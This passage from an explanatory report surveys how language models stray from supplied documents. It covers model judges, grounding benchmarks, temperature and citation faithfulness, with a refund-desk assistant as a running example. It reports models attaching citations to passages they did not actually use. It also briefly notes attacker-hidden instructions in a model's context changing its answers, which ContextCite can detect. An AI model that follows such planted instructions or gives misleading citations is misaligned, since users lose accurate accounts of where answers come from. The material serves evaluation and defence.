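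Some researchers instead examine the model that wrote the answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how much each part of an answer depended on the document and how much on the model's own earlier words. This requires access to the model's internals.

### Omissions and true additions

Deciding whether an answer contains an error is easier than listing every error in it. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025; presented at ACL 2026) introduces a benchmark for listing errors. It contains 1,405 summaries, of which 1,121 have at least one error. The researchers annotated the summaries themselves. The model being tested describes each error in words, and GPT-4o matches these descriptions with the researchers' list.

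Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models tested, with an F1 of 0.67. Its precision was 0.66 and its recall 0.67, so about a third of the errors it reported weren't real, and it missed about a third of the real ones. All four models date from 2024, and current models may well do better.

In many of the false alarms, the models flagged details that the summary had left out, although the prompt told them to check only what the summary contained. At the refund desk, such a verifier might flag a correct reply about the 14-day limit because it doesn't mention the manager. The models also often failed to recognise that a claim followed from the document when it didn't appear there word for word.

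The most common misses were true statements that the source didn't contain. In one example, a source says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. To test whether remembered knowledge was the cause, annotators took true additions that a model had missed and replaced them with similar but false ones, such as the wrong city. The model caught 88.1% of the false versions. The source supported neither version, so the model had apparently been judging whether the additions were true instead of whether the source supported them.

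FaithJudge seems to have the same weakness. It passed 50 of 84 summaries whose worst fault was a "benign" addition, meaning information that was not in the article but was supported by general knowledge or common sense.

This makes a model judge least reliable on the errors the refund assistant is most likely to make. If the assistant invents a rule about original packaging, the judge may pass it because many shops have such a rule. Requiring the judge to quote the supporting sentence would help, because ordinary software can check whether that sentence is in the procedure.

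Peisakhovsky and colleagues also found that asking a model to list every error in a summary, and failing the summary if it listed any, gave a higher F1 than asking a yes-or-no question about whether the summary was consistent. The yes-or-no question made models more cautious about flagging summaries, so they missed more of the inconsistent ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the refund assistant makes 1,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported. A verifier catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

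| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, are correct. The verifier isn't unusually bad, since FaithJudge's rates on FaithBench were 81% and 13%. False flags outnumber correct ones because there are 19 times as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

The check still helps a reviewer, who can find 40 of the 50 errors by reading only the 135 flagged claims. Only 1.2% of the 865 claims that passed are unsupported. But the verifier is poorly suited to blocking flagged replies automatically, because a five-claim answer with no errors has a 41% chance of at least one false flag, assuming false flags occur independently.

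The share of flagged claims is also a misleading estimate of the error rate, here 13.5% when the truth is 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that medical researchers have long used for imperfect tests. Written for flags, it is

$$u = \frac{f - w}{c - w},$$

where $f$ is the share of claims flagged, $w$ the share of good claims wrongly flagged, $c$ the share of unsupported claims caught, and $u$ the estimated share of unsupported claims. In this example,

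$$u = \frac{0.135 - 0.10}{0.80 - 0.10} = 0.05.$$

The shop has to estimate $c$ and $w$ by having people label a sample of claims, and small errors in those estimates matter. If it estimated $w$ at 8%, the corrected figure would be 7.6%, and at 12% it would be 2.2%. In one of the study's own examples, with a less accurate judge, it took about 200 labelled answers to narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points. A range that wide would be of little use to a shop whose true rate is about 5%.

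The verifier's errors also distort comparisons between assistants. If a new version made unsupported claims only 2% of the time, the verifier would flag 11.4% of its claims instead of 13.5%. The error rate would have fallen by more than half, but the share of claims flagged would fall by only about a sixth.

### Can a model replace a human judge?

One reason not to rely on model judges is that they often disagree with people. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. GPT-4o and the assessor each rated the passage as giving full, partial or no support, and their ratings matched 56% of the time. GPT-4o tended to give higher ratings, often choosing partial support where the assessor chose none.

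A newer model may still disagree with human raters about individual answers. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a policy assistant for students, GPT-5.4 and human raters scored answers for grounding from 0 to 2. Their averages were almost identical, at 1.67 and 1.63, but their agreement on individual answers was only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were close because many of the differences cancelled out.

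The bias can also be towards strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that a human annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Judges might also favour answers from their own model. Tamber and colleagues found little sign of this in a small check. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second for faithfulness, while two other judges ranked it first.

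One argument for model judges is that human labels are a poor standard. Thakur and colleagues had another person reassess a sample of the cases where GPT-4o and the original assessor disagreed. That person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original assessor 31%. Some assessors had overlooked supporting text in the middle of a passage. Others seem to have relied on what they already knew about the topic, much as models do. One person's judgments are weak evidence, but other studies have found similar lapses.

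Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that people tend to pass a summary when most of its sentences are supported, although the definition requires every sentence to be supported. They looked at summaries that people had passed but where five open models had all flagged the same sentence. A reviewer confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators re-examined 408 answers from a popular test set, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, a verifier that caught the missing errors would have lost marks for them.

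A model's agreement with human raters also depends on which people a researcher asks. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored 1,600 summaries with one model and compared its scores with existing human ratings. For consistency, the correlation was about 0.6 with three experts and 0.03 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so random carelessness doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's scores did.

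*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, puts typical agreement among people on tasks such as judging faithfulness at 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Its model judges mostly fell in the same range, which doesn't prove them right, since people and models can both be wrong. But because people also disagree this much, low agreement alone doesn't show that the model is at fault.

Pooling several judges does not always work better than using one. On FaithBench, majority votes among FaithJudge models scored 80% to 81%, below the 84.0% that o3-mini reached alone, though pooling did help on some other test sets. Models tend to make the same mistakes. In Thakur's sample of disagreements, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the human assessors. A flag from every judge is fairly strong evidence of an error, as the 61 confirmed sentences suggest, but a pass from every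 judge is weaker evidence that the document supports the claim, because they may all be relying on the same true fact that the document lacks.

Model judges are better at comparing systems than at deciding individual cases. In Thakur's study, GPT-4o matched the assessors on only 56% of pairs, but it ranked the 45 systems in much the same order. The refund desk could reasonably use a judge to choose between two versions of its assistant, or to decide which replies a person should read first, but a pass doesn't prove that a reply is grounded.

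The shop needs careful human labels to measure how accurately the judge checks the shop's own replies. People should label one claim at a time, since they can easily overlook a single bad sentence when judging a whole reply. At least two people should label each claim independently and then discuss their differences. Bao and colleagues used mostly specialists in the field, but even their agreement was sometimes as low as 0 before discussion. The shop needs to measure the judge's error rates again whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt.

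## How often current models stray from a supplied document

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the tasks on one public test of grounding and 13.6% on another. A test of open models produced failure rates from 1% to 78%. The figures differ mainly because the tests count different things as failures. All the figures date from March 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

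### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding has 1,719 tasks. In each, the model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. In one task, the document is a study of pregnancy after 40 and the request is for a summary of the complications. The people who wrote the requests avoided any that needed calculation or expert knowledge.

An answer passes if it meets the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. Without the first condition, a model could score well by being vague. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company faced challenges, which is supported but useless.

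When the test launched in December 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) reported a top score of 83.6%. A preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 87.8%, according to LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects published scores. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a second version of the test, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. Cheng and colleagues list GPT-5 at 69.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.1%, GPT-5.1 at 50.0% and o3 at 36.2%.

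The tasks in the two versions are the same, but Google replaced the model judges and changed their prompt. To choose the new judges, Cheng and colleagues compared several candidates with human ratings of 320 answers. People had accepted 79% of those answers. The published precision and recall figures imply these results:

| Judge | Good answers it passed | Bad answers it caught | Share of all answers it passed |
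|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 99% | 15% | 96% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 88% | 29% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 79% | 28% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 83% | 49% | 77% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 73% | 68% | 64% |

The old judges would give this set of answers an average score of 86%, and the new ones 70%. That 16-point gap is large enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 14-point fall without any change in the model. The human figure of 79% is about halfway between, so the old judges were too lenient overall and the new ones are too strict. The new judges catch many more bad answers, but they also reject about twice as many good ones.

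If the judges made the same mistakes on every model's answers as on those 320, a model that never strayed from the document would score only about 78%. So Gemini 2.5 Pro's score doesn't mean that 26% of its answers strayed.

But the assumption can't hold for every model. Correcting for the judges' error rates gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a true failure rate of about 10%, and o3 an impossible 116%. Either the judges are harsher on o3's answers, or many of those answers failed because they didn't meet the request, and the overall score doesn't show which.

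The ranking is more useful than the percentages, but it may favour the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which came second and third among the 15 models tested. Cheng and colleagues use judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own answers, but averaging the two reduces this bias without removing it. A Claude model, for example, can't benefit from it because neither judge is from its own family. On the other hand, developers can't easily train a model to pass the tests, because Kaggle, the Google-owned platform that runs them, keeps some of the tasks private.

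### Vectara's summaries

Vectara, which develops the HHEM classifier, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. It instructs them to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to a fifth of the original length. The commercial version of HHEM then scores each summary, with the usual cut-off of 0.5.

About half of the articles are straightforward, such as a news feature on panic attacks. The rest are more complex, like a chip manual's explanation of which pins determine the start-up order. Models made more errors on the complex articles, and generally on longer ones.

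In November 2025, the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%. These rates are higher than those on the company's earlier leaderboard. That leaderboard used 1,000 articles and no longer separated the best models clearly.

The error rate leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise. Suppose a model would get 60 of 1,000 summaries wrong, an error rate of 6%. If it declines 50 difficult articles, including 30 it would have got wrong, its rate falls to 30 in 950, or 3.2%. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarises. Its chart of the best 25 models includes only those that summarise at least 95%, a threshold the model in this example would still meet.

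With more than 7,700 articles, chance can't explain the difference between 3.3% and 13.6%. A consistent bias in the classifier might explain some of it. The classifier can easily check phrases copied from an article, but it has more chances to raise a false alarm when a model rewrites or combines sentences.

### Does reasoning make grounding worse?

Several of the models above 10% write out their reasoning before they answer. Vectara had already reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated more than DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning itself could plausibly make a model stray from its document, since a long chain of reasoning can introduce an unsupported statement that the model then repeats in its answer.

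Other results don't fit that explanation. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* for short documents, in its August 2025 form, the reasoning model o3-mini-high had an error rate of just 0.8%. Vectara also runs a leaderboard that uses FaithJudge, the model judge that sees other answers with their errors marked. It covers question answering and writing from data as well as summaries. Tamber and colleagues introduced it because of the limitations they saw in existing detectors. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives these error rates:

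| Model | Writes out reasoning first | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 6.65% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Yes | 9.78% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 11.94% |
| o3-mini-high | Yes | 12.52% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.85% |

Here, two reasoning models did better than both models without reasoning, and o3-mini-high fell in between. The rate for o3-mini-high was also about 15 times as high as on the short-document leaderboard, which suggests that the task and the judge can greatly affect the result.

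Scores on FACTS Grounding also don't show whether reasoning helps a model keep to a document. GPT-4.1, which doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 45.6%. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, GPT-5 scored far higher, but o3 scored lower and o4-mini scored 29.3%.

None of these comparisons runs the same model on the same documents with its reasoning switched on and off, as a fair test would. Even DeepSeek's two models, which share a base, differ in their later training. The evidence shows that some reasoning models do poorly at keeping to documents, but not that reasoning is the cause. It therefore doesn't give buyers grounds to reject a model just because it reasons.

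### Inventing answers to trap questions

Google's two judges and Vectara's classifier make mistakes, so their scores mix those mistakes with the models' own. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoids this problem with RIKER, a method that uses templates to turn a database of made-up facts into documents. This means the correct answer to every question is known in advance, and a program can score the replies by fixed rules, without a model judge.

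Some questions ask for a fact in one document, and others require combining facts from several. Trap questions ask about something that none of the documents mention, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. At the refund desk, a trap question might ask about the guarantee on kettle KT-240 when the shop sells only the KT-204, so any specific answer would be made up.

Roig tested 35 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and processed 172 billion tokens in total. The table shows the share of trap questions for which some of these models invented an answer. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across the temperatures and hardware tested, so a builder who hasn't tuned these settings should expect somewhat higher rates.

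| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6% | 7.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

At 32,000 tokens, the typical model invented answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Only seven of the 35 models stayed below 10%, and GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 1.19%.

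These percentages cover only trap questions, so they aren't the share of all replies to customers that are wrong. If one question in ten had no answer in the documents, GLM 4.5 would invent an answer to about one question in 1,000 overall.

### Finding facts and not inventing them

A model that is good at finding facts in a document may still invent answers when a fact isn't there. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91.5% and 90.2% of the questions about a fact in a single document. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the trap questions, which ask for facts that aren't there, while Llama 3.1 70B invented answers to 49.5%.

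Suppose the refund desk gets 900 questions that its documents answer and 100 that they don't. At those rates, GLM 4.5 Air would fail 77 of the answerable questions and Llama 3.1 70B would fail 88. If the shop tested only answerable questions, the two models would look nearly equal. But on the other 100, GLM 4.5 Air would invent about three answers and Llama 3.1 70B about 50.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict how often it invents answers. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights invented answers at rates of 40%, 50% and 27%. Roig suspects that some developers train their models not to invent answers. This would explain why model families differ so much, but the study didn't examine how the models were trained.

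### Longer documents

Of the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 were less accurate overall at the longer length, typically by about ten percentage points. The exception was a very small model that did badly at both lengths. Invention rates changed less consistently. MiniMax M2's rose by less than a percentage point, GLM 4.7's fell from 16.3% to 10.4%, and GLM 4.5 Air's rose from 3.4% to 12.4%.

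At 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers to more than 10% of the trap questions. But only 11 models were tested at that length, and GLM 4.5, the best at both shorter lengths, wasn't among them, so the result doesn't rule out a rate below 10%.

The clearest example is GLM 4.6, whose invention rate doubled between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then jumped to about 70% at 200,000. A builder who tested it only with a short handbook would not have seen this. A model's maximum input length is only the amount of text it accepts, so a builder needs to test the model with as much text as the finished assistant will receive.

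As the supplied text grew longer, accuracy fell faster on questions that combined facts from several documents than on questions about a single fact. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B still answered 82% of single-document questions correctly. Its accuracy on questions that required counting, comparing or adding across documents fell from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 61% at 200,000. A shop that asks a model for every exception to its returns policy faces this problem even when the whole handbook is in the model's context.

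### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If a model gives token $y$ a probability of $p(y)$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{\sum_z p(z)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the refund assistant gives "14" a probability of 90% and "30" a probability of 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "14" rises to 98.8%. At zero, the software picks the most likely token, so the assistant always outputs "14".

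Lowering the temperature makes answers more consistent but doesn't increase the document's influence on them. Many builders set it to zero for factual work, and in this example that helps. But if the assistant assigned a 60% probability to the wrong answer, "30", it would be wrong every time at a temperature of zero and right 40% of the time at a temperature of 1.

Roig ran every model at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, but a higher temperature gave the lowest invention rate in 53%. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to 0 can increase invention for most models.

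That conclusion is too strong. Three of the four temperatures were above zero, so if temperature had no effect, one of those three would be best about 75% of the time. Zero was best more often than the remaining 25%. A model's overall accuracy also rarely varied by more than three points between its best and worst temperatures.

A better reason to avoid temperature zero with long documents is that a model can get stuck repeating itself, and it can't break the loop if it always picks the most likely token. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B ran to the output limit in 14% of its replies at temperature zero, but in only 2% at temperature 1. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.6% of replies at zero and almost never at 1. For most models, the problem was negligible at 32,000 tokens. A refund assistant with a short procedure can therefore use zero, but an assistant that reads long manuals may do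 better at 0.4 or 0.7.

### Why the tests disagree

Vectara names IBM's Granite 4 among the models with the lowest error rates in its summary test. But in Roig's test, three Granite 4 models invented answers to between 43% and 78% of the trap questions, even at the shortest length.

The two findings are compatible. A model can summarise an article well by staying close to its wording. But the document doesn't contain the answer to a trap question, so the model has to detect that the answer is missing and report it.

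| | FACTS Grounding | Vectara's leaderboard | RIKER's trap questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | An answer with any unsupported claim, or one that doesn't meet the request | A summary that scores below 0.5 | A specific answer when none exists |
| Task | Long answers, summaries and rewriting | Summaries of up to a fifth of the article's length | Questions about missing facts |
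| Amount of source text | Up to 32,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens | About 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens |
| Who or what decides | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | Vectara's classifier | Fixed rules and a database |
| Declining to answer | Fails if it doesn't meet the request | Left out of the error rate | Correct |

A very cautious model could therefore do badly on FACTS Grounding and get a perfect score on the trap questions, while its caution would have little effect on its Vectara error rate. FACTS Grounding also requires long answers and fails the whole response for one unsupported claim, which raises its failure rates.

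### Choosing a model

FACTS Grounding is most relevant to a buyer who needs long answers written from a supplied document. It can help narrow a list of candidates, but the buyer shouldn't treat a difference of two or three points as meaningful or read a score as the share of trustworthy answers. Vectara's leaderboard suits someone choosing a model to summarise articles, but its low error rates don't show how a model will behave when a customer asks about something the documents don't mention.

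RIKER comes closest to the refund desk's problem with questions that its procedure doesn't cover, but it has limits. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, an enterprise AI company, and tested no commercial models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The documents came from templates, so they are more regular than real staff handbooks. A shop can use the results to rule out some open models, but not to estimate the error rate of a commercial product.

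An open model's results can depend on how a company runs it. DeepSeek V3.1 invented answers to 6.4% of the trap questions on one set of servers and 14.4% on another, at the same length and temperature. Roig suspects that the second set ran the model on an older version of the software. Hardware made little difference for the other models. A builder who updates that software should repeat the tests, even if the weights haven't changed.

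A shop can also write its own trap questions, because it knows what it sells and what its procedure leaves out. It could ask about a kettle that doesn't exist, or a return fee that the procedure never mentions, and count how often the assistant invents an answer. Even if the assistant invents nothing on 100 such questions, it could still invent answers to up to about 3% of questions like them. Mixing in questions that the procedure does answer would show whether the assistant also refuses needlessly.

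## Citations, and tests that change the document

The owner of the refund desk could have the assistant cite a step of the procedure after every claim, so that staff, and customers who open the citations, can check replies faster. But a citation shows only where a reader might find support. A model that learned the time limit from other shops' websites can still cite step 3. To find out whether the model took the limit from the document, someone has to change the limit there and see whether the answer changes.

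### How an answer gets its citations

In the simplest set-up, the software numbers the passages and prompts the model to write "[3]" after anything it takes from passage 3. The model generates those characters the same way as the rest of the reply, so it can cite the wrong passage or one that doesn't exist.

Other systems let the model finish its answer and then search for a passage that supports each sentence. The passage may be good evidence, but the model may never have seen it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a citation can't reflect how the model reached its answer.

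Software can also require an exact quotation and create the link only if it finds the same words in the document. This rules out invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. "More than 14 days have passed since the purchase" is a genuine quotation from the refund procedure, but it doesn't support a reply that counts the 14 days from delivery.

### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they follow. Suppose the assistant's five-claim reply about refunds had these citations:

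| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers have 14 days from purchase | Step 3 | Yes |
| The assistant needs the order number | Step 1 | Yes |
| The assistant can approve up to £50 | Step 5 | Yes |
| A manager handles larger refunds | None | – |
| The money arrives within five days | Step 5 | No |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60%, and precision is 3 out of 4, or 75%. If the assistant dropped the last citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%, but the reply would still contain the invented payment time.

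Both measures give a trivial claim the same weight as an important one. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations on the words "novel" and "the choice" and none on "three months", which is what the user asked for.

### Citing a passage the model did not use

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. A model that recalls an answer and then looks for a passage to match is "post-rationalising", and its citation can be correct without being faithful.

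They tested this on Command R+, which Cohere developed and trained to answer with citations. They took a few words that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of another passage and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage for those words 12% of the time when the passage was chosen at random, and 57% of the time when it was relevant but hadn't been cited in the first answer.

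Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control without the pasted words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still there.

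Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set that used other web pages. In one version of the test, the pasted words went into a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, but in the control, without the pasted words, it did so 100% of the time, so the high rates don't show that the pasted words attracted the citations.

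Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The rewards never depended on the citations, so this isn't surprising.

If the citation moves to the cartoon passage, that shows the model matches words when it cites. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the Ledger article and then cited the cartoon. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the pasted words are in the cartoon passage, so citing it could even count as following instructions.

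van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B for the cause. They ran the same question with a relevant and an irrelevant one-sentence document, and copied pieces of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which of them switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences, so citing may run partly in parallel with answering. But the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was all the model needed to do. A harder test would use a document that names the right kettle and doesn't answer the question.

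A customer who opens step 3 and finds "14 days" has good evidence for the time limit, wherever the model got it. Whether the model used the document or its memory matters when the shop changes its rule, because an assistant that answers from memory will keep giving the old figure, possibly with a citation to the new text. It also matters when a reader can't easily judge the source, as with a long court ruling, and trusts the answer because the model appears to have worked from it.

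### Replacing a fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, measured how often a model's answer comes from memory. They looked for a number, often a year, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

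The share of claims that came from memory was 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (half a billion weights) and 13.3% for the largest (14 billion). Llama 3.1 8B had a higher share than any of the Qwen2.5 models, at 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, between 89% and 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

These percentages depend on how much the researchers changed the numbers. Qwen2.5-7B kept to its memory 4.6% of the time when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they moved it by 120 to 200 years, presumably because the larger changes made the dates less plausible.

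An early version of the test was also faulty because it changed the text of each passage but not its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, so a model that answered "2016" could have read it in the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

The largest Qwen model reacted in a third way in about a quarter of all cases. It gave the altered number, added the real one and said that the source seemed wrong. That would be the most helpful reply for many users.

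Abbas and colleagues then tried to identify, without changing the document and asking again, which claims came from the model's memory. A small verifier that checks whether the cited text supports the claim did no better than chance. They attribute this to the model choosing citations that agree with its memory. That can't explain their own result, because the cited text in the altered passages gave a different number, which a better verifier should have detected. The explanation does hold for ordinary documents, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree and a verifier has no mismatch to find.

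The best signal tested compared the probability of the disputed number with and without the passages, but fewer than half of its flags were right at any setting. The signal mostly detected whether the model could answer from memory, not whether it had done so. Of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have produced without any passages, 191 still followed the altered text.

### ContextCite: removing sentences at random

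Replacing a fact requires someone to know which fact to replace. ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, instead tries to find which sentences in the context led to a statement. It works like this:

1. The model answers as usual, and the user picks a statement in the answer.
2. The software splits the context into sentences.
3. It removes a random selection of them, each sentence having an even chance of staying.
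4. It calculates how probable the original statement is, given what remains. The model doesn't write a new answer.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, typically 32 times or more.
6. It fits a linear formula that predicts the statement's probability from the sentences present.

The formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the statement, and $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, can take any value, which suits a linear formula better than a probability that has to stay between 0 and 1.

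In one example, the context has 98 sentences and the software uses only 32 removals, which would normally be too few to estimate 98 weights. The fitting method, Lasso, makes 32 enough by penalising large weights, so that most become exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences.

Suppose the refund handbook states the 14-day rule twice. The model answers "14 days" with 90% probability (log-odds 2.2) if at least one copy is present, and 30% (log-odds −0.8) if neither is. Removing one sentence at a time would suggest that neither copy matters, because the other copy remains. Removing sentences at random takes out both copies about a quarter of the time, so the linear fit gives each copy a weight of about 1.5, which the penalty then shrinks slightly.

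ContextCite looks for the text that caused a statement, even if that text doesn't support it. If the assistant misreads step 5 and says that a manager must approve a £35 refund, a search for supporting text finds nothing. ContextCite should point to step 5, so the builder knows what to reword.

On three sets of tasks and two small models, ContextCite's scores predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as the alternatives, including scores based on the model's attention. When instructions that an attacker had hidden in the context changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked them as the strongest influence more than 95% of the time.

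The method requires dozens of extra runs and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't provide. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes faster but somewhat less accurate ways to run such removal tests, for example on a smaller model.

ContextCite works less well when a document only confirms what the model had already learned. If the model would output "14 days" 88% of the time without the handbook, removing the rule barely changes the probability, so the rule scores near zero. An invented claim also gets scores near zero. Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B and found it no better than chance at separating remembered claims from those that followed the passages.

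### Removing the whole source

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, tested a cheaper measure that takes only two runs. A model scores each sentence of a finished answer with the source and again without it:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\log p(y_t \mid \text{with source}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{without})\big],$$

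where $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the sentence and each probability also takes the earlier tokens into account. If the source raises the probability of "14" from 20% to 90%, that token adds 1.5 to the sum. A small gap suggests that the sentence didn't need the source, so the program flags it.

Bouke compared the gap with other detectors on the same sentences. Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing scores 0.5.

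| Method | Summaries, reports from data and answers | Meeting summaries | Short factual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck, a trained verifier | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

With a smaller scoring model, the gap still reached 0.717 on the first set and took about 1/47 of the judge's computing power. But MiniCheck was far more accurate and took less than twice the computing power of that version of the gap, so a builder who can run MiniCheck has little reason to use the gap.

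The gap is least reliable on short factual answers, which the scoring model can often produce from memory. It can also miss an invented sentence on the same topic as the source, because the source makes any sentence on that topic more probable. For example, a page about returns makes packaging a likely subject, so an invented rule about original packaging could go undetected.

The scoring model doesn't have to be the model that wrote the answer, and in Bouke's tests it never was. A builder can therefore use an open model to check replies from a commercial one. The gap then shows how much the scoring model depends on the source, which may differ from how much the model that wrote the answer relied on it.

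### Removing only the answer

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, asked each question twice, once with a passage that answers it and once with a nearly identical passage that lacks the key fact. A model passes only if it answers correctly with the first passage and abstains with the second, so a model that always answers or always abstains scores zero.

They gave 3,344 such pairs to 39 open models. The best, Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, passed 64%. It answered correctly 78% of the time when it had the fact and abstained 83% of the time when it didn't. Of the 39 models, 35 answered without the fact more often than they abstained with it.

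The models sometimes answered correctly without the fact, which suggests memory or a lucky guess. In most model families, the larger models did this more often.

Twelve of the models can run with or without written reasoning, so the results also allow a like-for-like comparison of the two modes, which the public leaderboards lack. The table shows how often four of these models answered when the key fact was missing.

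| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 34% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 30% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28% | 57% |

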